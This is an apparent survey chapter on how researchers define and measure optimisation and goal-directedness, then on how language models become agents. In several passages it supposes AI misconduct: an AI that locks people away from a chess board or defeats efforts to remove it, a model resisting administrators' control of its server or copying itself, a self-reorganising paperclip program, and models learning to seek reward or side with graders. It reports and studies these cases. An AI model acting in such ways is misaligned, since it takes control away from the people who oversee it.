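Not every first guess works, though Flint writes that it can be any number. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program never moves. A first guess of −1 leads to the negative square root. With a step size of 0.05, a first guess of 4 leads to −7.2, then to about 65, and the numbers then grow without limit. These exceptions fit his definition well enough, because he says elsewhere that every basin of attraction has an edge.

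People building a house are an optimising system too. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push moves it into a new orbit and it doesn't return to the old one. The balls on a billiard table aren't one either, because they come to rest in quite different places if someone moves one of them.

### What the new definition gets right

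The bottle cap fails Flint's test because its basin is no larger than its target. Water already in the bottle stays there, but a drop that escapes does not return. A tree passes because it grows to full size from a seed or a sapling, and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base. Flint thinks the tree should pass, and remarks that no machine of the time could recover from so much damage.

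Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimiser. In his view, a person trying to earn money and the economy together form an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of it, but asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan wanted to know whether a particular program was an optimiser, but on Flint's view such questions do not always have an answer.

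The definition also allows for degrees. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a small fence is enough to stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. The robot and the valley together can cope with many more disturbances than the valley alone, so Flint counts them as a stronger optimising system. Richard Taylor's torpedo on a rope would also count, but only as a weak optimising system.

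The robot is more fragile in one respect, because a tiny change to its code might disable it or reverse a sign so that it takes the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Flint calls the second possibility retargetability. No tiny change to the valley would send the ball to the top of a hill. A retargetable system keeps all its skill when its objective changes, as the process that trained GPT-2 did when a bug reversed its reward.

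### Metal bars, black holes and unused memory

Flint's readers soon found systems that fit the definition but don't seem to be optimising anything. One reader asked about a metal bar. Heat flows through the bar until it is all at the same temperature, whatever pattern of heat it starts with. If someone then warms one end, the temperature evens out again.

Flint's discussion of the universe as a whole suggests a reply. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all the possible arrangements of its matter are close to that state. The target therefore takes up almost the whole basin, so the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. The same is true of the bar if we count the ways its atoms can share its energy, because the temperature is close to even in nearly all of them.

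But we could count temperature readings instead. If we divide the bar into ten sections and record each section's temperature as one of 20 values, there are about 10 trillion possible patterns, and only 20 have the same temperature in every section. The target is then tiny, so the bar looks like a strong optimiser. Counting arrangements of atoms also gives wrong answers elsewhere. When a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, its energy turns into heat, and the atoms can be arranged in more ways afterwards than before. The ball would fail the test for the same reason as the bar, although Flint says it passes.

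Another reader made this point about living things, using the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil. Flint suggests we could assume an outside source of power, or ask only what a system does up to a certain time. These changes address the objection that everything eventually decays, but they don't settle what to count.

A further objection relies on the same gap and concerns a program that sets 100 unused bits of memory to zero every second. The bits can start in any of 2¹⁰⁰ states and always end up in the same one. Including them in the description makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times larger without changing the size of the target, so the program appears to be an immensely strong optimiser even though its result serves no particular purpose. The reader who raised this suggested using the simplest adequate description of each system, but doubted that two observers would always agree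 on which description that was, a difficulty the combination lock also raised.

The researcher Ramana Kumar asked whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy would make the galaxy a system that optimises for having a large black hole in the middle. Very little could dislodge the black hole, so the galaxy seems to meet the definition. This example is harder to dismiss as a trick of counting. The black hole would be robust because of its mass, not because anything in the galaxy had found a means to an end. Robustness therefore doesn't always come from the ability that Yudkowsky had in mind.

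One reader raised the opposite objection, that Flint's definition is too narrow because it applies only to things that happen over time. A program can find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by working out that the slope is 2(x − 3) and solving 2(x − 3) = 0, which gives 3 in a single step. This is optimisation in the ordinary sense, but the program never improves on a guess, and if someone changed a number halfway through, it would get the wrong answer. Flint asked why it was a problem for the definition to cover only things that happen over time, but agreed that the one-step solver was a fascinating case.

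If the description includes the whole computer, which starts with no answer in its memory and ends with the right one, the solver counts as an optimiser, but so does a program that prints 3 whatever the question. The search definition also excludes the solver, which represents its objective but considers only one answer. Yet an AI that could calculate the best way to take over a power station in one step, without comparing plans, would be no safer than one that searched.

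A case more relevant to safety is an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set exactly as it is for as long as possible. The goal doesn't cover what happens once somebody moves a piece. Like the bottle cap, the AI preserves an existing state but does nothing to restore it. The definition therefore seems to exclude the AI, even though it might lock up everyone who came near the board. To include it, we have to describe more than the chess set, so that a hand reaching for a pawn counts as a disturbance. The AI then easily meets the definition, because it has many ways to stop the hand.

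### Which definition tracks danger

The table applies the definitions to five familiar systems. The jammed lock's dial has rusted at the correct code. The lock's objective is to be open, the tree's is to reach full size, and the chess engine's is to beat a weaker opponent.

| System | Much better result than without it | Internal search | Selection or control | Recovers from disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
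| Thermostat | Yes | No | Control | Yes |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | Neither | No |
| Tree | Yes | No | Control | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Control, with selection inside | Yes |
| Jammed lock | Yes, compared with a random dial | No | Neither | No |

None of these five things is dangerous, so every "yes" would be a false alarm if people used the definitions to find dangerous machines. Defining an optimiser by internal search gives the fewest false alarms, but it still includes the program that finds the square root of 2, and it excludes the heat-seeking missile if it steers by a formula. This definition is more useful for predicting what kind of mistakes a system will make than how much harm they will do.

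Flint's definition comes closest to tracking danger, if we ask how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome and not just whether it can overcome any. A thermostat can correct for an open window but not for being unplugged. A chess engine can counter almost any move its opponent makes, but it can't respond to anything that happens off the board. The superintelligent bottle cap has the same target as a plastic one and would be dangerous only because it could overcome people's attempts to remove it, perhaps even by military force.

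A reviewer of Flint's essay thought the definition was still too broad. Bacteria spread through a population despite many obstacles, so a pandemic would count as a risk from optimisation, as would runaway global warming. These are real dangers, but they require quite different methods. The reviewer wanted to add the ability to learn to the definition. On this account, an agent can steer towards its target in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug, but they can't read about a new drug and prepare for it. The most informative disturbances are therefore those that a system has never encountered and that people design specifically to stop it.

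Definitions based on behaviour best describe the danger, but nobody can safely test them on a powerful AI. To find the edge of its basin of attraction, people would have to run the AI, try to stop it and see whether they succeeded, which is what Filan hoped to avoid. A definition based on the AI's internals could in principle give a warning beforehand, but only if people can read those internals.

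Researchers at Dovetail Research, whose work on slightly wrong values appeared earlier, write in *Defining optimization* that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and that people tend to feel they know one when they see it. They are willing to call the ball in the valley an optimiser, though a boring one, and hope that a definition of agents will pick out the more interesting cases. Other researchers have turned to probability and causal models for a more exact test. Even a perfect definition might be impossible to check on a real system, so the Dovetail researchers are also looking for approximate ways to estimate how strongly a system optimises and what its target is.

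## Mathematical tests for goal pursuit, 2018 to 2026

In 2008 Shane Legg objected that a trivial program can earn an enormous score in bits, and he later helped devise a different kind of test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. The first treats the system as a device, which follows a rule for reacting to its inputs, and the second treats it as an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal.

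### Rules against goals

Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than the idea that the stone wants to reach the ground. That idea doesn't explain why the stone falls along a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "turn on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room at 20 degrees". AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a network that can choose good moves without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing its goal, to win at Go, takes only a few words.

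The calculation uses Bayes' rule. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a list of candidate goals, and D is its probability averaged over a list of candidate rules.

Orseau and his co-authors tried the method on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each candidate rule sets the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion candidate rules but only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. Descriptions by rule and by goal both allow for some mistakes.

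One path led straight to the magenta balloon. The negative logarithm of its probability was 18.16 under the rules and 11.31 under the goals. The difference of 6.85 means the goals made the path about 940 times as probable as the rules did, which put the probability that the triangle was an agent at 99.9%. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the rules made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the goals did. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36, the triangle still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

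The distinction between agents and devices is close to the one between an optimiser and a faulty machine. A triangle that skilfully reaches the wrong balloon still counts as an agent. For a triangle that moved at random, the test gave a 92% probability of being a device.

But the result depends on what is on the lists. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It clearly counted as an agent if the researchers allowed goals to change along the way, but if they didn't, the rules predicted the same path far better. A triangle that headed for an empty corner might also look like a device, because none of the four goals mentions corners. This is a serious weakness in a test for dangerous AI, because people most need to detect the goals they didn't expect.

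A longer list of rules causes the opposite problem. Orseau and colleagues also consider using every rule that a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter programs. One of these rules is "work out the quickest way to the magenta balloon and take it", which describes an agent as a device by adding some code for planning. The length of that extra code limits how strong the evidence that the triangle is an agent can become, however long somebody watches it. The researchers suggest a penalty for rules that take a long time to compute. They warn that this could make everything look like an agent, because the penalty would not count the computation needed to plan for goals, so they would also penalise goals more heavily, by an amount the observer chooses.

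### A mouse on ice

The Bayesian test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it might classify a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe as trying to stop the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Discovering Agents* and proposed a test based on hypothetical behaviour, in which a system is an agent if it would act differently were its actions to have different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would count as an agent, since it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

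Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese at one end. The mouse chooses left or right, but it is standing on ice. It ends up where it intended with probability p, and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q. Choosing right therefore improves the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, compared with choosing left, by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

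With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.4, because the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. Suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1. The formula then gives −0.4, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left once it has learned of the change. If they instead change the ice so that p = 0.25, the mouse should also switch to left, because that will usually make it slide right. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would do as well as the real one at first, but it would not switch in either case.

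Let π(m) be the way a system chooses when the world works in way m. The system is an agent if π(m) differs from π(m′) for some m and m′, and if this difference disappears when its choices have no effects. The second condition excludes a weathervane, which turns with the wind whether or not its turning affects anything.

The same method can distinguish an objective from an instrumental subgoal, which no measure in bits does. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means of getting cheese.

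Kenton and his co-authors do not count a thermostat as an agent, because it would keep turning on a cooler in a cold room if somebody swapped it for the heater. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Reinforcement learning is also an agent by this definition, but the policy it produces is generally not, because the policy stops adapting when training ends. The process that trained GPT-2 to write obscene text would be an agent, but the finished model probably would not.

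This test helps separate optimisation pressure on a system from optimisation by it, but it doesn't separate dangerous systems from safe ones. A guided missile with a fixed program may never adapt to reversed controls, yet can still hit its target if nobody reverses them. A frozen system might also pass the test if it can take in new information, as a person can change plans on hearing that a road has closed.

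Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option and that experimenters can change each part of the world and let the agent learn about the change. A real animal that wanted cheese but learned slowly might therefore fail the test. To test an AI that controls a power station, experimenters would also have to change how its actions affect the electricity supply, which they could do safely only in a simulation.

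### Better measures in bits

The definition based on adaptation classifies a system as an agent or not, and the Bayesian test gives the probability that it is one. Neither measures how strongly the system steers events. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to improve on the 2008 measure, which uses the ranking of outcomes but ignores how much better one is than another.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to arrive late, on time or early if nobody makes a special effort, and the customer values these outcomes at 0, 6 and 9. A courier who delivers early scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on the 2008 measure, and would score the same if early were worth a million. The post considers a new formula:

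score = −log₂ [Σ p(y)(u(y) − w), over outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − w), over all outcomes]

Here p(y) is the default probability of outcome y, u(y) is its value, and w is the value of the worst outcome. Early delivery accounts for 9 of the 15 units of value available, a share of 0.6, so it now scores 0.74 bits.

The formula has two faults. First, delivery on time scores 0 whether it is worth 1 or 8.9, because the worst outcome never contributes to either sum. The formula was meant to give the second best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best. Second, the score depends on outcomes that cannot happen. If somebody adds a parcel that destroys the customer's house to the list, with a value of minus a million and a probability of zero, early delivery goes back to scoring about 1.58 bits. The post mentions this sensitivity, but describes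 the score as falling instead of rising.

A method based on work by the researcher John Wentworth converts values into probabilities, so that each extra unit of value doubles an outcome's probability and is worth one bit. The number of bits therefore depends on the choice of unit. A courier would score a hundred times as many bits if the customer measured value in pence instead of pounds.

A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), lists the properties a good measure should have. It should change smoothly and not depend on the unit or zero point of the values. It should be 0 if an action leaves the expected value unchanged, and higher for an action that achieves a higher expected value. The score for an uncertain result should be the average of the scores for its possible outcomes.

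The post proves that any measure that meets all these conditions is just expected value on a new scale. The averaging condition means that each outcome has its own score. Since actions with a higher expected value must score higher, these scores rank every gamble in the same way as the original values. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the scores can then differ from the values only in their unit and zero point. The condition about unchanged expected value fixes the zero point. One measure that meets the conditions is

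score = (expected value with the action − expected value by default) ÷ (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two reference outcomes, much like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. With early and late delivery as the reference points, a courier who always delivers early scores (9 − 5) ÷ 9, or 0.44. This only restates how much better off the customer is.

"Impossibility" is a slightly strong word for this result, because the conditions can all hold together. But they seem unable to produce a measure that gives us new information. According to the post, a cleverer choice of scale might still produce one.

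The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His score is the smallest change to the default probabilities, measured by KL divergence, that would produce a result at least as good. If a parcel has a 50% chance of arriving on time by default, a courier who raises that to 75% scores 0.21 bits, and one who raises it to 99% scores 2.33 bits. A courier who also rearranges the customer's furniture scores no higher, because the measure ignores wasted effort. But a courier who is certain to be on time has an infinite score, which makes the measure awkward for very reliable systems.

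A commenter questioned the aim of rewarding better results. Someone who wants money could take a menial job, or could rob a person at gunpoint, get away with it and end up with less than the job would pay. The smaller gain surely doesn't mean that the robbery took less optimisation power. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation. Someone assessing a dangerous AI would want to know both how much optimisation power it has and how well it uses that power, since an AI that uses a rare ability poorly may use it better later.

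### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott, who worked on the 2023 posts, later helped develop a measure with a more specific purpose, which was to track how strongly AI systems pursue goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces this measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Under MEG, a system's choices are goal-directed towards a given utility function to the extent that we can predict them by assuming that the system is optimising that function.

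The supposition needs to allow for imperfect systems. For every level of success that a system could have, the researchers therefore find the most random behaviour that achieves it, since this adds the fewest further assumptions. For a single choice, the probability of choosing d after observing s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) ÷ Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the choice and the sum covers all the options d′. The number β describes how reliably the system picks good options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best. A negative β describes a system that prefers the worst.

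MEG uses the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour π, and compares its predictions with random guesses:

MEG = max over β of E_π [log π_β(d | s) − log (1/n)]

Here n is the number of options. If the system makes several choices, MEG adds up the terms for all of them.

The researchers' example is another mouse, this time on solid ground, which sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is log 2, because exp(β) is then 2 and exp(−β) is ½, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behaviour. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with log ½, or −0.69, for a random guess. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

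| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always reaches it, because neither result is likely by chance. MacDermott and his co-authors note that anyone who wants to distinguish the two can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. The unsigned score has an advantage for safety, since a model that reliably seeks out the text people rate worst is also pursuing a goal.

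MEG does not depend on the unit of utility. If the cheese were worth twice as much, the best β would be half as large and the predictions would be the same. But scores for different tasks are hard to compare, because the maximum score grows with the number of choices. A mouse that makes ten choices perfectly scores 6.9, ten times as much as a mouse that makes one, though it may not want the cheese any more strongly.

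The researchers also prove that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect. Suppose the utility function gives 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. The expected utility is the same however the mouse behaves, so the most random behaviour that achieves it is to choose entirely at random. A prediction based on that behaviour is no better than a random guess, so the mouse scores zero.

Researchers may suspect that a system is influencing something without knowing in which direction. A video recommender, for example, might be changing its users' preferences. They can then use MEG to search through all the utility functions that depend on those preferences and find the highest score. The search must exclude utility functions over the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system that always acted the same way in the same situation could get the maximum score, as with Rohin Shah's utility function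 for a twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for this reason, we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its MEG score must be at least as high for tomorrow's result as for next week's. Testers can therefore find evidence of a distant goal before it comes about. But MEG can't show whether the system wants tomorrow's result for its own sake. Finding that out would take an experiment that breaks the link between tomorrow's result and next week's, like the one with the mouse on ice.

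### The cliff experiments

The researchers tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 everywhere else. The researchers calculated one score for this reward and another for the best utility function a small neural network could find.

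In one experiment, they made a good policy worse by mixing in random moves:

| Setting for random moves | MEG for the official reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fell towards zero, as the researchers expected. But even with few random moves, the score for the reward the policy was built to pursue was less than a tenth of the score for the function the network found. A likely reason is that in the model of a goal-seeker, mistakes that lose little reward are common and mistakes that lose a lot are rare, whereas this policy was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. Random faults can therefore give a policy a low score for a goal it does pursue.

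In the other experiment, the policies were optimal and the researchers made the goal easier by enlarging the target area. The score for the official reward was 37.8 with a target of one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 with two, three and four squares. If many behaviours lead to success, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. The score for the best function found stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies always headed for the nearest target squares. A goal that included only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the official goal did.

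These were small experiments, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It also requires running different policies in the same surroundings, so recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. The researchers suggest that tests under changed conditions might separate real goals from apparent ones.

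### Stones and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its first examples are variations on a mouse looking for cheese. In one, there is no cheese, so no way of looking for it is better than any other. In another, the mouse is replaced by a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In all three, nobody can tell optimal behaviour from random behaviour.

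Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They accept that a mouse without cheese scores zero on MEG, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This objection is weak, because when the highest and lowest possible scores are both zero, no behaviour could provide evidence of goal-directedness. They are less sure that the proof about things a system cannot affect also covers the black hole. But the same reasoning applies whenever every move leads to an equally good result, so the mouse in the black hole case also scores zero.

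A score of zero is not evidence that a goal is absent. Richard Taylor's knight, who spends his life looking for a Grail that does not exist, would score zero for finding it. MacDermott and his co-authors accept this limit and describe MEG as a measure of evidence. The limit matters for safety because an AI that wanted to copy itself to other computers would score zero for doing so while it was not connected to them. The score could rise as soon as somebody connected it, without any change in the AI.

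The stone raises the question of how to tell a lack of desire from a lack of ability. Suppose one mouse has a perfect nose but goes to the cheese only 80% of the time because it isn't very hungry. Another always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80% of the time. If an experimenter records where the cheese is and where the mice go, both mice score 0.19 on MEG. If the experimenter instead records what the second mouse smells, that mouse scores 0.69, because it always makes the best choice it can given what it smells. MEG can therefore separate goal pursuit from competence only if the experimenter knows what the system can perceive.

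Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues that addresses this problem. Testers measure what a system can do, work out the best result it could achieve with those abilities, and compare that with the result it actually achieves. The test would not count the stone's staying still against it, because the stone cannot move. The method works only if the system shows its full ability when testers measure it.

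Other objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, that particular piece, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can rule out some of these goals by offering it other food, but they can always describe the goal in more detail. The problem is harder with a second mouse, which has to decide, if it sees the first walk away from the cheese, whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may have to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of choices.

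Another approach is to look for goals inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks to do one of two sorting tasks, and trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, though they acknowledge that the programs they used may be to blame. The result is also weak evidence about agents, because a network that sorts points into two groups isn't steering anything.

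### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to what the system encounters. They argue that each of these depends on the observer's choices, which together they call a reference frame.

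The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. A system's goal is even harder to pin down than this boundary. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An extra principle is needed to decide which goals are meaningful. Whether a system adapts also depends on how it is described, because a program that always reacts the same way to the same input changes its actions when the input changes but never changes its rule.

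Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and no formal proof, but the other tests in this area support their argument. Kenton and his co-authors say that their result depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and his co-authors add that the same mouse can be an agent or not under Kenton's definition, depending on whether the modeller includes separate variables for how the world works.

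A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a frame of reference. The speed of a car depends on one, for example, but it is easy to choose the frame that matters to a pedestrian in the car's path. Physicists also have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, but nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and his co-authors suggest choosing the frame that gives the best predictions. This would exclude the rock's supposed goal, which doesn't help predict what the rock will do.

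The best reply to both critiques is that safety testers can test for particular goals. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that a language model might try to stop its administrators from controlling the server it runs on. Testers could choose "the administrators still have control" as the variable, put the model in a simulated server and calculate its MEG. The score would depend on the variable and the simulation, but anyone who used the same ones would get the same score, and a high score would be worth investigating. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use if people state their assumptions. Testers can still miss a goal that involves something they never thought to measure, as in the yellow triangle example.

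### Scores and danger

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, whatever the goal is, so a high score does not mean that the system is dangerous. The mouse that always finds the cheese has the highest score possible for its task. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Both deliveries could earn the same score.

The score doesn't reflect what is at stake either. An AI that makes a single choice between two options cannot score more than 0.69, even if one of them starts a war. Since an easier goal lowered the scores in CliffWorld, an AI with a hundred ways to cause a disaster might score lower for causing it than an AI with only one. Testers would need to assess separately which outcomes a system favours, what it has access to and how well it copes with people who try to stop it.

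Levine adds that a drone with a friendly goal is unsafe if its beliefs are false. If its map marks a highway as the customer's address, it will put the pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only where the pizzas landed would find the drone strongly goal-directed towards the highway, and could not tell whether it had a wrong goal or a faulty map. Correcting the map would reveal which, because a drone trying to reach the customer would then fly to the right house, while a drone aiming for the highway would use the corrected map to find it.

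## Language models that became agents, 2022 to 2026

Levine's drone flies to an address because its designers built it to deliver things. A language model starts out with no such job. Its developers first train it to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers call the result a base model. Training adjusts the model to reduce

−log p(next token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs the model 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs it 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to what happens in the world after somebody reads the text.

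A base model given the start of a recipe will continue the recipe. If somebody replaces the last line with the start of a ransom note, the model will probably continue the ransom note rather than return to the recipe. The builders in Alex Flint's example, by contrast, put their wall back up when someone takes it down.

By 2022 the machines with the widest knowledge did not seem to be steering towards anything in particular, which unsettled the argument about optimisation power. That year the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a language model can imitate characters who have goals without having a goal of its own. It might supply the next move for a chess master or for a beginner, depending on whose game is in the prompt. It may therefore be a mistake to ask what the model itself is aiming at.

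### The paperclip program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, another essay from 2022, argues that a model with no aims could still start something dangerous. Its fictional example is a text predictor with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but without the features that usually worry people. The model has no desires and keeps no memory between uses. It can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time, and it has no information about the date or the computer it runs on.

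A user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

The model needs no hidden motive to give this answer. It needs only the information that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas might produce more paperclips than trying one. But the program has a fixed objective and a procedure for finding ways to achieve it, which the model lacked.

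The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay then describes what could have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one call to the model identifies poor coordination among the calls and produces code to improve it. Later calls add a shared record of results, until one branch of the system is much better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The system now improves itself in order to get paperclips, although nobody trained the model to do either.

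Simple prohibitions don't help much in the story. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends calling a different model. If the user only wants advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to a technology that could kill everyone. The "tiger" of the title is the ability to find extremely good answers, and agents are its "teeth" because setting up an agent is often one.

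The first half of this argument is convincing. A consultant asked how to sell more shoes may well recommend hiring a sales manager, even if the consultant doesn't care about shoes. The second half depends on many more steps succeeding. The essay points out that errors build up in code, and it asserts with little argument that every sufficiently capable model will end up killing people through agents. The user's refusal to run the program also matters, because the program can't get any paperclips unless someone runs it.

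One commenter objected that claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power" are false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. Whether this is right depends on whether we rank the model's possible answers or states of the world. Suppose the model could have given a million different answers, and this program would produce the most paperclips if somebody ran it. If we rank the answers by how many paperclips they would produce, the program scores about 20 bits on Yudkowsky's 2008 measure, even though the model is not an agent. If we rank states of the world, an answer that nobody acts on scores zero. Flint's definition also supports the commenter, since the running program might recover from setbacks but a model that answers once cannot.

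The essay is more persuasive about where the danger comes from. The model supplies good ideas, and a simple loop around it makes the system persistent. By 2026, products built on such loops were common. In a typical AI agent, a program runs the commands that a model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next command, sometimes repeating this for days.

### What reward does to a model

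Developers usually turn a base model into an agent with further training, including reinforcement learning. It is tempting to conclude that the finished model wants reward. Alex Turner, who had earlier led the work on POWER, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the model by

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

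θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, R is the reward, and α sets the step size. The last term is the direction of change in θ that would make action a more likely in situation s.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it puts a piece of litter in a bin. When it drops a can in the bin, the update strengthens whatever computation led it to do so. When it stands still, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. The reward sets the size of the update, but the robot may never observe the reward. Training could be strengthening an interest in tidy streets, an attraction to shiny objects or a desire for reward, and the update formula doesn't show which.

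Turner concluded that reward shapes a model's thinking but does not automatically become its aim. If a robot has never pressed its own reward button, reward has never strengthened that behaviour. If the robot has come to care about tidy streets, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so could change what it cares about. A person might refuse an addictive drug for the same reason.

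The argument also weakens Turner's earlier theorem as a guide to trained models, because the theorem describes policies that collect as much reward as possible. But the argument doesn't show that models never seek reward. A model that knows it is in training might aim to score well, and training would strengthen that aim in every task where it worked, whereas an interest in litter would help in only a few. Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and found that its tendency to side with the grader rose during reinforcement learning. Models can therefore learn to seek reward, but finding out whether a particular model has done so takes an experiment.

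### Looking for plans

A model that acquires an aim might pursue it by planning or by habit. In 2021, Evan Hubinger defended defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options such as plans. At the time, nobody could check whether large networks did this. Researchers have since found some evidence of planning.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network can suggest a move without a separate search through future positions. The researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal activity, to identify the move the network would make after its opponent's reply. In positions with a single best line of play, the probe was right 92% of the time. Interfering with the activity at squares involved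 in that later move disrupted the network's choice of its current move, which suggests that the network was using the information.

Language models can plan ahead too. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", the word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. The model was planning only a line of verse, though, and had no obstacles to overcome.

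Behavioural tests cover longer tasks. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues applied their test, which adjusts for differences in ability, to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the models did less than they were capable of, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole grid given to it as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no inner walls to a complete maze. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density, or 3,000 attempts in all.

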